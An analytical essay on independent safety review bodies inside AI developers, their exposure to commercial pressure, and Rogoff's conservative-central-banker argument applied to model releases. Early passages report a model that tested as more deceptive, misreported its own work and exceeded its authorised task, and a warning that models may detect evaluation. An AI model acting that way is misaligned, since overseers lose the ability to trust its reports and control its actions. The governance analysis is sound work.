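# Independent safety review bodies within AI developers and their insulation from commercial pressure

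## What is an independent safety review body, and what is it protected from?

An independent safety review body is a committee, trust, board or officer, inside or attached to an AI developer, that judges whether the developer's models are safe enough to train, use or release. "Independent" means that its members can make that judgement without regard to what the firm would earn from approving a model. Several leading developers have such a body, though their membership and powers differ considerably.

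OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, faced a typical decision of this kind in September 2026, when it was planning an October launch for a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In OpenAI's own tests, the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It was also less prone to laziness on difficult tasks, an improvement customers would like. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between the two kinds of change and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI announced the delay the day before its annual conference for software developers,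 where Sam Altman, the chief executive, was to give the keynote, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

OpenAI decided against the October launch, but that doesn't establish who had the authority to approve it. It's also unclear whether the head of safety systems, or anyone else, could have stopped the launch if Altman had wanted it to go ahead. Hatheway (2026) raised the same worry in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* about an earlier case, when OpenAI's rival Anthropic withheld its Mythos model over cybersecurity risks. She objected that the public depends on the discretion of a few executives, even when they choose well.

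### Where a review body can sit

Shareholders own a company and normally elect its board of directors. The board sets broad strategy and hires and can dismiss the chief executive, who runs the firm from day to day. Boards do much of their detailed work in committees, such as an audit committee that checks the accounts and a compensation committee that sets executives' pay. Directors owe a legal duty to the company, which in an ordinary American firm comes close to a duty to its shareholders.

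OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. This helps a board that wants to hold a model back, because the directors can cite the public purpose when investors object. It does much less to restrain a board that wants to release one, because, as Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* points out, the directors themselves decide how to weigh the interests.

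A safety review body can be a board committee, a body above the board, or a group of staff. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is made up of directors of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of the operating company's stock. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust sits above the company's board. Its five trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

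Staff bodies are closer to the evidence than trustees are. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) reported that, as of October 2024, a team of OpenAI researchers tested models for dangerous capabilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to take a case to the leadership and the board. In July 2026 OpenAI placed its whole safety department under a vice-president for research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the merger would give safety engineers a say much earlier in development and launch decisions, according to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı* in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. It may well do so, but it also means that the head of safety reports to someone who is also responsible for research progress. In general, staff testers see nearly all of the daily work and trustees see little of it,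 but staff are much easier to dismiss.

### Advice, review, delay and veto

If a review body can only advise, the firm can ignore it. Axon, the company that makes Tasers, had an ethics board of this sort. In 2022 Axon announced plans for Taser-carrying drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine members resigned, which was about the only strong response available to them.

A right of review is somewhat stronger. The firm must submit each model to the body before acting, and the body examines the evidence and records a finding. The firm can still go ahead if the finding is unfavorable, but the written record may later appear in court or in the press.

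A body with the power of delay can make the firm wait until it has met some condition or a set time has passed. OpenAI imposed such a delay on itself in August 2026, when it paused some model work after finding that its coming model, GPT-6 Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It added safety testing and released the model in early September, at first to a limited set of organisations, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported.

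A body with a veto can block a release for as long as it disagrees, even if the chief executive wants to go ahead. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra does not show that anyone holds such a veto, although it looks like one from outside, because the firm changed its own mind.

In a fast market, a delay can have much the same effect as a veto. A September 2026 Mozilla report, cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, put the leading closed American models just over four months ahead of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A four-month delay would use up nearly all of that lead. A review body that can renew a delay as often as it likes effectively has a veto.

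### What commercial pressure consists of

The best public account of this commercial pressure comes from Anthropic, which had to describe its business to investors before listing its shares in November 2026. Its revenue depends on customers' use of its models, and new models increase that use. The company said that staying at the frontier inherently involves a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*).

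Anthropic has to pay its bills whether or not it releases a model. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, and four quarters at that rate would bring in about $68 billion, slightly less than the year's commitments. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that because revenue varies with use and many of the costs are fixed, slower growth could strain the company's liquidity and raise the risk of default. This puts steady pressure on Anthropic, but one late model would not ruin it, because it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it sold any shares to the public.

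Investors can also attach conditions to their money. Business Standard reports that under the terms of OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in late 2024, the money would become debt unless the company converted to a more conventional for-profit form. This put pressure on OpenAI to change the structure that was meant to limit investors' influence.

Timing matters more as a share listing approaches, because a bad test result just before the sale can lower the price of the whole company. Anthropic's listing raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, and Altman gave safety concerns as the reason, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Whatever the motive, the delay postpones one source of commercial pressure.

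Commercial pressure also comes from rivals. OpenAI's August pause came days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were strong enough for it to continue. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to pace itself, and ten days later the company released a new version of its Opus model, as Wang and Soni noted.

Staff face commercial pressure through the shares they own. Anthropic's employees, other than the founders, could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, and most existing holders had to keep the rest for up to 180 days. These employees presumably include many of the people who test the models. A safety scare in those months would lower the value of the shares they and their colleagues still held.

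Commercial pressure does not always push towards release. Anthropic told investors that a failure to manage safety risks could damage its brand and its results, and that the market would reward trustworthy systems. This is plainly right for some faults. A coding assistant that misreports its own work is a poor product as well as an unsafe one, and OpenAI might have held GPT-6.1 Astra back on commercial grounds alone. The argument is weaker when the harm falls on people who are not customers, or when it is larger than the company. Anthropic itself warned that the damages from a catastrophic incident might be too large to insure, International Business Times Australia reports. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, and everyone else bears the rest of the loss. A firm that considers only its own losses will therefore take too much of this kind of risk, even if it calculates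 those losses perfectly.

### How the pressure reaches an overseer

Commercial pressure can reach overseers through the people who appoint and remove them, the people who supply their information, and what they personally stand to lose by saying no.

Commercial pressure can most visibly reach a review body through appointments. In the arrangement that Caputo described, OpenAI's chief executive chose the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group after consulting the board, membership rotated every year, and nothing protected members from removal. Under such rules, the chief executive can influence members without threatening them. Even a legal power to remove the chief executive may not be enough to protect a body's independence. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but within days he was back and that board was being replaced.

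A review body can also be weakened, less obviously, through the information it receives. OpenAI's directors learned about dangerous models from groups that the chief executive had staffed. If the researchers saw a danger and the advisory group did not, the group could recommend doing nothing, and the directors could have had no occasion to use their powers, however broad those were.

Outsiders can fill part of the gap, although Hatheway observed that most researchers able to evaluate the strongest models work for the firms that build them. In November 2026, OpenAI began to admit assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, under protocols that include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. But Anthropic told investors that models may notice when they are being evaluated, which limits how well the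 company can assess their safety. Even an overseer with full access to the company's files would have this problem.

When an overseer refuses to approve a model, the firm loses revenue, and it matters how much of that loss falls on the overseer. An overseer who owns shares loses money directly. A salaried overseer without shares may lose a promotion or a job, which is why Caputo proposed paying safety staff from a fund that does not depend on the company's growth. A trustee with no shares loses almost nothing by refusing a dangerous model, but also loses almost nothing by refusing a safe and useful one.

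### Delegation, the commitment problem and the preference gap

Delegation means giving someone else the right to make a decision that one could have kept. For example, a guest who drives to a party might give the host the car keys and ask the host to judge at midnight whether to return them. The guest has delegated that decision only if the host can refuse to return the keys. If the guest can take them back anyway, the host is just giving advice.

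The guest has a commitment problem that economists call time inconsistency. A promise can be the best choice when it is made but tempting to break later, so others do not believe it. At seven in the evening the guest sincerely intends to take a taxi, but at midnight it is raining, the taxi is forty minutes away, and the guest feels fine. Governments face a similar problem with interest rates before an election, which is one reason many countries have independent central banks. An AI developer faces it when it promises in spring to hold back any model that fails a certain test, and a model that fails is ready in autumn, a week before a rival's launch.

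The preference gap is the difference between how much weight the overseer and the firm each give to safety. For example, a grandmother might forbid children to climb a tree that their parents would let them climb, even if she and the parents agree exactly on the odds of a fall, because she minds a fall more.

Suppose a launch is worth $1 billion and carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $50 billion of damage. A firm that counts the damage at face value expects $0.5 billion of harm and launches. An overseer who weights damage three times as heavily counts $1.5 billion of harm and refuses. With those weights, the firm would launch at any accident risk below 2%, and the overseer only below about 0.67%. They disagree about models whose risk falls between those thresholds, but agree about models that are clearly safe or clearly dangerous, however much their values differ.

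### Independence and caution

Independence is different from caution, though people often confuse the two. An overseer is independent if the firm cannot choose them at will, dismiss them for an unwelcome answer, control what they learn, or penalize them for a refusal. A cautious overseer gives more weight to safety. A retired judge with a secure term, no shares in the firm, and a settled view that people exaggerate the dangers of AI is independent but not cautious. A safety researcher may worry a great deal about the next model and still lack independence, because she reports to a manager at the company and her savings are invested in it.

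In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi criticized Anthropic's trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' lack of a financial stake is good evidence that they are independent, but almost no evidence of how they would weigh a small chance of catastrophe against a very profitable launch.

Pessimism is also different, because it is a belief about how likely an accident is. Wang and Soni report that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has put the probability that AI could kill humans within the next decade above 10%. Two people who dread an accident equally can still disagree about its likelihood. Better tests may bring their estimates closer, but won't settle a disagreement about how much an accident matters.

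The remedies also differ. Long terms, a separate budget and a ban on shareholding can make an overseer independent, but they don't change the overseer's values. Choosing a cautious person does change the values, but the firm gives up little control if it can replace that person the next year. An independent overseer who shares the firm's values will decide roughly as the firm would without the pressure of an upcoming launch. If the firm's judgement without that pressure gives enough weight to the harm others would bear, independence is enough protection, and the overseer doesn't need to be more cautious than the firm.

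## Why would anyone give a decision to a person more cautious than themselves?

Economists studying inflation in the 1970s and 1980s found that a government can get a better result by its own standards if it hands control of inflation to someone who dislikes inflation more than it does. This can be true even when the government weighs inflation against jobs exactly as its citizens do and no election is coming. The finding is an exception to the usual practice of delegating to someone who wants what you want. Parents name a guardian who would bring up their children much as they would, and by the same reasoning a firm would look for an overseer who shared its values and then shield that person from pressure.

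### Plans that come apart

The argument starts from a problem with promises, which *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates with a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses there, and the government announces that it will not build dams or levees to protect anyone who does. Once families live on the plain, though, protecting them becomes the best choice. Families can foresee this, so they build, and army engineers then build the levees.

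Patents have the same structure. Once an invention exists, letting everyone copy it is efficient. A government that always did what was best at the moment would therefore cancel each patent as soon as the invention existed, and people would stop inventing. Hardly anyone recommends this, because the effect on the next inventor is obvious. Kydland and Prescott complained that economists advising on inflation were overlooking the same effect.

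The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), which explains why the pair won the Nobel prize in economics, gives a starker example from taxation. A government can raise the revenue it needs by taxing wages or income from savings. Before anyone has saved, it would choose a moderate tax on each. Once people have saved, a tax can't shrink their existing savings, so the government does the least damage by taking all the income from savings before taxing wages. People foresee this and save nothing, so the whole burden falls on wages and everyone is worse off than under the moderate taxes.

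The party guest who gave up the car keys has a slightly different problem, because what the guest wants changes when it is late and raining. The government in these examples wants the same thing throughout and understands the economy perfectly. It goes wrong because, before it decides, people have already acted on what they expect it to do. Kydland and Prescott wrote that policymakers should not have discretion, but not because policymakers are "stupid or evil". The two had set out to show that standard planning methods would still work when people anticipate policy, and at first they thought the difficulty was minor.

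### Why surprise inflation ends up surprising nobody

Employers and workers agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, wages buy less, labour becomes cheaper for employers, and they hire more people. Unexpected inflation therefore lowers unemployment for a while. A government can have a respectable reason for wanting this. Barro and Gordon (1983) pointed out in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* that income taxes and unemployment benefits discourage work, so the ordinary level of employment may be lower than would be best for the public as a whole.

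Suppose everyone expects no inflation. A small rise in prices would do almost no harm and would create extra jobs, so the government lets prices rise. But workers and employers can foresee this, so they would not have expected zero. Suppose they expect 2%. The government may still gain by going to 3%, in which case 2% was the wrong forecast too. The process stops only at a rate, say 5%, where a little more inflation would hurt as much as the extra jobs would help. Everyone then expects 5% and the government delivers it, but employment is at its ordinary level, so the country has gained nothing from the inflation.

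A government that cares more about jobs ends up with higher inflation but no extra jobs. Barro and Gordon noted that if it cared only about jobs, inflation would not settle at any level. Resolving to deliver zero inflation doesn't solve the problem, because if people have agreed their wages expecting 5%, unemployment jumps. Barro and Gordon compared advising such a government to keep prices stable with advising a firm to produce more from the same inputs.

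Rogoff (1986), in *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy*, explained why individuals have no reason to solve the problem by agreeing to expect low inflation. No single worker can affect the national inflation rate, and a worker who forecasts it wrongly just signs a bad contract. All of them would like inflation to be lower, but each does best to forecast it accurately.

Governments are tempted to create surprise inflation not only to boost jobs but also to reduce the real value of their debt, which amounts to a tax that their lenders can no longer avoid. Lenders understand this as well, so Barro and Gordon's theory predicts higher inflation when public debt is larger, and in wartime, when governments badly need the money.

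### Why a person and not a rule

Kydland and Prescott wanted a simple rule, so that everyone would notice a breach. They suggested that Congress could set rules for monetary policy that took effect only after two years, when most of the wage contracts that made surprise inflation tempting would have run out. Barro and Gordon also saw their results as an argument for binding rules.

A simple rule works badly when something unexpected happens. If oil prices double or a bank panic spreads, it may be worth accepting some inflation to save jobs, but a zero-inflation rule forbids it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences concluded that a fixed rule may even be worse than letting the government decide case by case, because output would swing too much.

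In principle, legislators could write the exceptions into the law. In *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, a paper he gave in December 1986, Rogoff doubted that they could do it well. He thought economists then knew much better how to respond to an oil shock than they would have in 1960, and a law written in 1960 would have contained the older understanding. A vague emergency clause invites abuse, while a long list of exceptions makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the government is complying. Even a wartime exception requires someone to decide what counts as a war.

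Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) argued that society can do better by appointing a central banker who puts "too large" a weight on stable inflation compared with stable employment. This conservative appointee is free to respond to events, but everyone knows that he or she won't inflate much merely to create jobs, so they expect less inflation and get less. Debelle and Fischer's *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* contrasted this with Barro and Gordon's rule, which would need only a technical office to carry it out. Rogoff's solution needs somebody with judgement, and it depends on who that person is.

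### Deriving the result

A small model shows how much caution is worth having. Society's loss in a given year is

π² + λ(π − πᵉ + u − k)²

Here π is inflation, measured from the rate society prefers, and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed their wages. The shock u is random luck that affects employment, with mean zero and variance σ². Employment exceeds its ordinary level by π − πᵉ + u. Society would like it to exceed that level by k, which measures the temptation to inflate. The weight λ is how much society cares about missing its employment goal relative to its inflation goal. Squaring the misses makes large ones count disproportionately more. Economists also use this form in teaching, for example in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Time Inconsistency and the Inflation Bias* (2014).

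Events happen in a fixed order. The government appoints someone, the public forms its expectation, the shock arrives, and the appointee sees the shock and chooses inflation. The appointee agrees with society about everything except the weight on inflation, which is c instead of 1, and so minimises

cπ² + λ(π − πᵉ + u − k)²

An appointee with c = 1 has society's own values, and one with c = 2 minds inflation twice as much.

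By the time the appointee chooses, πᵉ and u have fixed values. Setting the derivative with respect to π to zero gives cπ + λ(π − πᵉ + u − k) = 0, and therefore

π = λ(πᵉ + k − u)/(c + λ)

The public knows this formula but has to forecast before the shock arrives. Since u averages zero, the forecast must satisfy πᵉ = λ(πᵉ + k)/(c + λ), which simplifies to πᵉ = λk/c. Putting that back into the appointee's choice gives

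π = λk/c − λu/(c + λ)

The λk/c part is inflation that everyone expected, so it creates no jobs. Economists call it the inflation bias. The rest is the appointee's response to the shock. When u is negative and jobs are disappearing, the appointee raises inflation to save some of them. Employment ends up cu/(c + λ) away from its ordinary level. The temptation k does not appear in that expression, so the government's desire for more jobs, however strong, does not raise average employment.

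To judge the appointee by society's standards, put these results into society's loss, with its weight of 1 on inflation, and average over the shocks. The expected loss is

(λk/c)² + λk² + σ²(λ² + λc²)/(c + λ)²

The (λk/c)² term is the loss from the inflation bias, and it shrinks as the appointee becomes more cautious. The λk² term is society's loss from having lower employment than it wants, which no appointee can change. The last term is the loss from shocks. Within it, λ² comes from the extra variation in inflation and λc² from the variation in employment that the appointee doesn't offset.

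### How much caution is best

Take λ = 1, k = 1 and σ² = 4, so that a typical shock is 2 in either direction.

| Appointee's weight on inflation, c | Cost of inflation bias | Standing disappointment | Cost of shocks | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (society's own) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 2.22 | 3.47 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 3.61 |
| Without limit | 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |

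In the top row, the loss is 4 whether the government decides for itself or gives the decision to an independent person with the same values. Independence protects a decision from outside pressure, but here the temptation comes from society's own wish for more jobs, which an independent person with society's values fully shares.

Some extra caution always reduces the total loss in this model if there is any temptation. Society's own weights, c = 1, give the best possible response to shocks, so the loss from shocks is at its minimum there and barely rises when c changes a little. But the inflation bias starts falling as soon as c rises above 1. Moving from c = 1 to c = 1.1 cuts the loss from the bias by about 0.17 and raises the loss from shocks by less than 0.005. Rogoff's proof relies on the same fact, through an envelope theorem.

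Each further increase in caution reduces the loss from bias by less. At c = 3, only 0.11 of that loss remains, while the loss from shocks is still rising towards 4. The total loss in the example is lowest when c is about 1.9, and is almost the same at 2.

In a bad year, a more cautious appointee lets employment fall further. When u = −2, employment would fall by 2 if nobody responded. An appointee with society's values lets inflation rise to 2 and limits the fall to 1. With c = 2, inflation reaches only about 1.2 and employment falls by about 1.3. An appointee who cares only about inflation holds it at zero and lets employment fall by the full 2. Rogoff's example in 1986 was a country that suddenly needs money to prepare for a war and could raise some by inflating away part of its debt. A central bank that cared only about inflation would refuse, which might do the country great harm.

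In the example, such a zealot leaves society worse off than making no special appointment, with an expected loss of 5 against 4. That result depends on the numbers, because the zealot does worse than an appointee with society's values only if σ² is greater than (1 + λ)k², which is 2 here. In a calmer economy with σ² = 1, the expected loss is 2 under the zealot and 2.5 under an appointee with society's values. A moderately conservative appointee, with c of about 3.2, still does better than both, at 1.73. As long as there are shocks, a zealot is never the best choice, and Rogoff described the best weight as "large, but finite".

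The zealot produces the same result as a law that fixes inflation at zero, since neither allows any response to events. The best possible arrangement would be a law that commits the government to respond to each shock as society would like and rules out the bias. The loss would then be 3. An appointee with c = 2 achieves slightly more than half of the possible improvement, and nobody has to list the shocks in advance.

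Later economists have found the same pattern with other differences in values. Chang (2022), in *Should Central Banks Have an Inequality Objective?*, studied an economy in which some people hold more money than others, and found that society should choose a central banker who is less egalitarian than itself. Such a banker gives extra weight to people with more to lose from inflation, which offsets the bias towards it. The appointee's values need to counter the temptation, and a general tendency to worry might not do that.

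The example uses invented numbers and squared losses chosen for convenience, so it can't show how large the problem is in practice. Afrouzi, Halac and Rogoff, in *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, used a more realistic model in which firms change their prices only occasionally, and found that the lack of commitment does large harm compared with a regime that targets inflation. Governments can also use contracts or inflation targets to steer a central banker. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, showed that a conservative appointee can still be worth having alongside these tools if wage setters learn something about a shock before they sign wage contracts, which makes the inflation bias vary from year to year.

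### People have to act on what they expect

A conservative appointee helps only by lowering the inflation that the public expects. If people expected zero inflation whoever was in charge, an appointee with society's values would produce a loss of 2.5 in the same example, one with c = 2 would produce about 2.8, and a zealot would produce 5. Any extra caution would increase the loss, because it would distort the response to events without lowering expectations.

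Kydland and Prescott required only that people have some idea how policymakers will behave, not that they predict it perfectly. They thought it implausible that people would simply project past prices forward when a new administration with different priorities took office. But people do have to form a view before the decision and act on it in a way that changes the outcome, as they do in the inflation case when they sign wage contracts. If nobody had to commit to anything until after the decision, the government would have no reason to appoint someone with different values from its own.

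### The public has to know whom it is dealing with

A conservative appointee does harm if people mistake them for an ordinary one. Suppose the central banker has c = 2, but the public believes that c = 1 and expects inflation of 1. On average, the central banker delivers inflation of about 0.67, so wages turn out too high and employment falls below its ordinary level. Society's loss is 4.44, worse than the 4 it would have been under an appointee who shared its values.

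The economist Matthew Canzoneri objected that the public can never be certain what a central banker's preferences are. Rogoff replied that the public doesn't need certainty, because governments can pick from groups of candidates who differ in their likely views, and people can learn something from a candidate's career, past statements and friends, much as voters do with politicians. This seems right, but a candidate who wants the job has a reason to sound tough. The less people know about the appointee's preferences, the more slowly their expectations will adjust, and the longer society bears the drawbacks of the appointee's caution before it gets the benefit.

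Besides preferences about inflation, Rogoff also saw a case for considering patience when making an appointment. An unusually patient person would think harder about how surprise inflation today affects expectations tomorrow. Long terms of office might have a similar effect on a less patient person.

### The government must not be able to take the decision back at once

With a c = 2 appointee in charge, people expect inflation of 0.5 when they agree their wages, and in a year without shocks the appointee delivers it. But once wages are agreed, the government would prefer inflation of 0.75, which would reduce that year's loss from 1.25 to 1.125. If it can overrule the appointee, it will, and people will foresee this. They will then expect inflation of 1 again, and the expected loss will return to 4, its level without the appointment.

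In Rogoff's description, Congress sincerely complains that the central banker is keeping interest rates too high, but reappoints him when his term ends because by then it is thinking about next year's inflation expectations. Such complaints are to be expected if the arrangement is working.

The appointment only has to last longer than the contracts people sign because of it. A legislature gives up enough control if it can abolish the central bank only after hearings, committee work and debate. Debelle and Fischer discuss later work proposing that a government could also keep the power to overrule the bank, at some penalty to itself, for use against very large shocks.

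Some economists think a central bank has no real independence, because it acts only as the government permits and the government would overrule it immediately in any serious conflict. Rogoff took this objection seriously. He answered that surprise inflation helps some people, such as debtors, and hurts others, such as creditors, so a legislature will rarely be unanimous about reversing the central bank, and the side that would lose can use procedure to stall. He admitted that nobody had yet worked this out fully.

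If the central bank really is a veil, the obvious alternative explanation for low inflation is the government's concern for its own reputation. In a version of the example without shocks, suppose people expect zero inflation until the government breaks its word, and then expect the full inflation bias for one year. Cheating cuts the government's loss this year from 1 to 0.5 but raises next year's loss from 1 to 2. The government will keep its promise if it gives next year at least half as much weight as this year.

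This would make a conservative appointee unnecessary, but reputation can easily fail to restrain a government. If everyone knows when the government's last year will be, it has nothing to lose by cheating in that year, so people expect it to. It then has no reputation to protect in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the present. In a second 1983 paper, Barro and Gordon found that the fear of losing a reputation could enforce some rules but generally not the ideal one. Shocks make reputation even less reliable, since people can't easily tell a broken promise from bad luck.

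Rogoff's main objection was that reputation could support many outcomes, good and bad, depending on what people believe will follow a broken promise. Nobody had explained, he said, why millions of strangers would settle on the beliefs that produce a good outcome. He thought legal commitments could help where reputation was not enough, even if they lasted only a short time.

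## Does the central bank argument hold for releasing an AI model?

Rogoff proved his result for central banks. It applies to an AI developer only if the developer gains when other people believe it will hold back dangerous models, those people act on that belief before the developer decides, and the developer is later tempted to release a dangerous model anyway. The best-documented case is Anthropic's, because the company publicly promised in 2023 to pause under certain conditions and withdrew the promise in February 2026.

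### Anthropic's promise to pause

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, tied capability levels to sets of safeguards. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need stronger defences against misuse and theft, and would stop if they weren't ready. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger told a sceptic that the company had committed to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures", in an exchange reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

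The promise always had an exception, which widened in October 2024. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic could at first loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival heading for global catastrophe. After the change, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.

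Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did change the company's behavior. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stronger safeguards because it could no longer show that its models gave novices little help with chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky credits the policy with getting busy teams across the company to cooperate on blocking such uses (*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). But also in May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the matching security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

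The next level was much harder to reach. Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, understood it to require protection against state-backed hackers. He saw no plausible way to achieve that within two years without pausing, perhaps for years, or doing something else that slowed the company just as much.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding safeguards are now in the second group. Anthropic kept its existing protections and added regular risk reports and a public list of nonbinding safety goals. It still promises to delay highly capable models if it has a clear lead, or if every rival with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. thezvi noted that this leaves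 out the most likely situation, a close rival with weaker safeguards.

Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not settle whether a model had passed a threshold, that governments had shifted their focus towards competitiveness, and that no company could meet some of the later requirements alone. In the policy, it argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful firms would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

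Karnofsky added another reason, the bad incentive the old policy created. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have forced a pause that he thought would have little public benefit. He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed it, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold it to account for breaking its word. A commenter on Karnofsky's post objected that nobody has committed to a pause if they can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky answers that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Williams and Freund, who work at the research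 institute GovAI, disliked the change at first. They came to think it was better to admit the constraints than to leave in place a promise the company would not keep, partly because they had already doubted that it would pause.

This looks much like a commitment problem. The promise was easy to make in 2023, when the pause was a distant possibility, and Anthropic withdrew it as a pause came closer. But the company had also learned that its tests were inconclusive and that governments were not going to bind its rivals, so it may have been responding to new facts rather than giving in to temptation. Outsiders can't easily tell which happened, just as the public can't easily tell whether a central bank has broken its inflation promise or responded to bad luck.

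Karnofsky also argues that AI changes too fast for binding promises, much as Rogoff argued against fixed rules. But Rogoff's solution was to appoint a conservative central banker. Anthropic instead replaced a rule with discretion, exercised mainly by its own chief executive and a member of staff.

A firm with discretion can still pause. Anthropic wrote in a later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it would "strongly consider pausing" even where the policy did not require it. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay is evidence of what the present leadership is willing to do, but it doesn't bind them or their successors to pause again.

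### Whose expectations matter

A conservative central banker is useful because employers and workers sign wage contracts before the bank acts. Few of an AI developer's customers commit in advance like this. A monthly subscriber can look at each new model and leave if it is bad. A company that has spent a year building its products around one developer's models has more reason to care what that developer will do later, but it will mostly worry about faults that would hurt its own business, so it has little commercial reason to pay extra for a promise about biological weapons.

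Staff are more like the workers in the inflation story. Someone who turns down other offers to join a developer because of how it promises to behave can't get back the years spent there if the promise isn't kept. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He says that he asks them to tell the companies they rejected, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He is describing his own company's strategy, and thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates may praise a practice to look like a good fit. People in the discussion of Karnofsky's post said that others had made career decisions because of the pause promise. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this but that he had seen few specifics.

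Legislators might not pass strict laws if they trust a firm to restrain itself, so a believable promise of restraint would be valuable to the firm. Anthropic says it hoped instead that its policy would become a model for legislation, and to some extent it did. Williams and Freund report that eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish them. Karnofsky doesn't think any government has come close to requiring a pause.

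The evidence on investors is ambiguous. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the November announcement, possibly because investors value caution. But Nolan also reports rumours that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, and those rumours may explain the rise instead. Anthropic raised a record sum in its share listing nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause, but nobody knows what it would have raised if it had kept the promise.

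Staff probably give a developer the best selfish reason to make its caution believable, and customers give it a weaker one. Neither reason is obviously large compared with the revenue from a leading model.

### Harm to outsiders is a separate problem

Suppose a release is worth 10 to the firm and an accident would cause 1,000 in harm, of which the firm would bear a fifth through lawsuits, lost customers and a lower share price. If p is the probability of an accident, the firm's expected gain is 10 − 200p, so it releases whenever p is below 5%. If society's total gain from the release is also 10, its expected gain is 10 − 1,000p, which is positive only when p is below 1%. An overseer who gives the full harm triple weight would use 10 − 3,000p and approve the release only when p is below about 0.33%.

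| Accident risk | Firm's expected gain | Society's expected gain | Decision of an overseer who counts harm three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 9.6 | 8 | Release |
| 0.5% | 9 | 5 | Refuse |
| 3% | 4 | −20 | Refuse |
| 6% | −2 | −50 | Refuse |

At a risk of 0.5%, the very cautious overseer blocks a release that would benefit everyone on average. At 3%, the firm gains 4 by releasing while outsiders lose 24. An overseer who counted all the harm once would get both decisions right, but the firm would forgo its gain of 4 whenever a model had a 3% risk.

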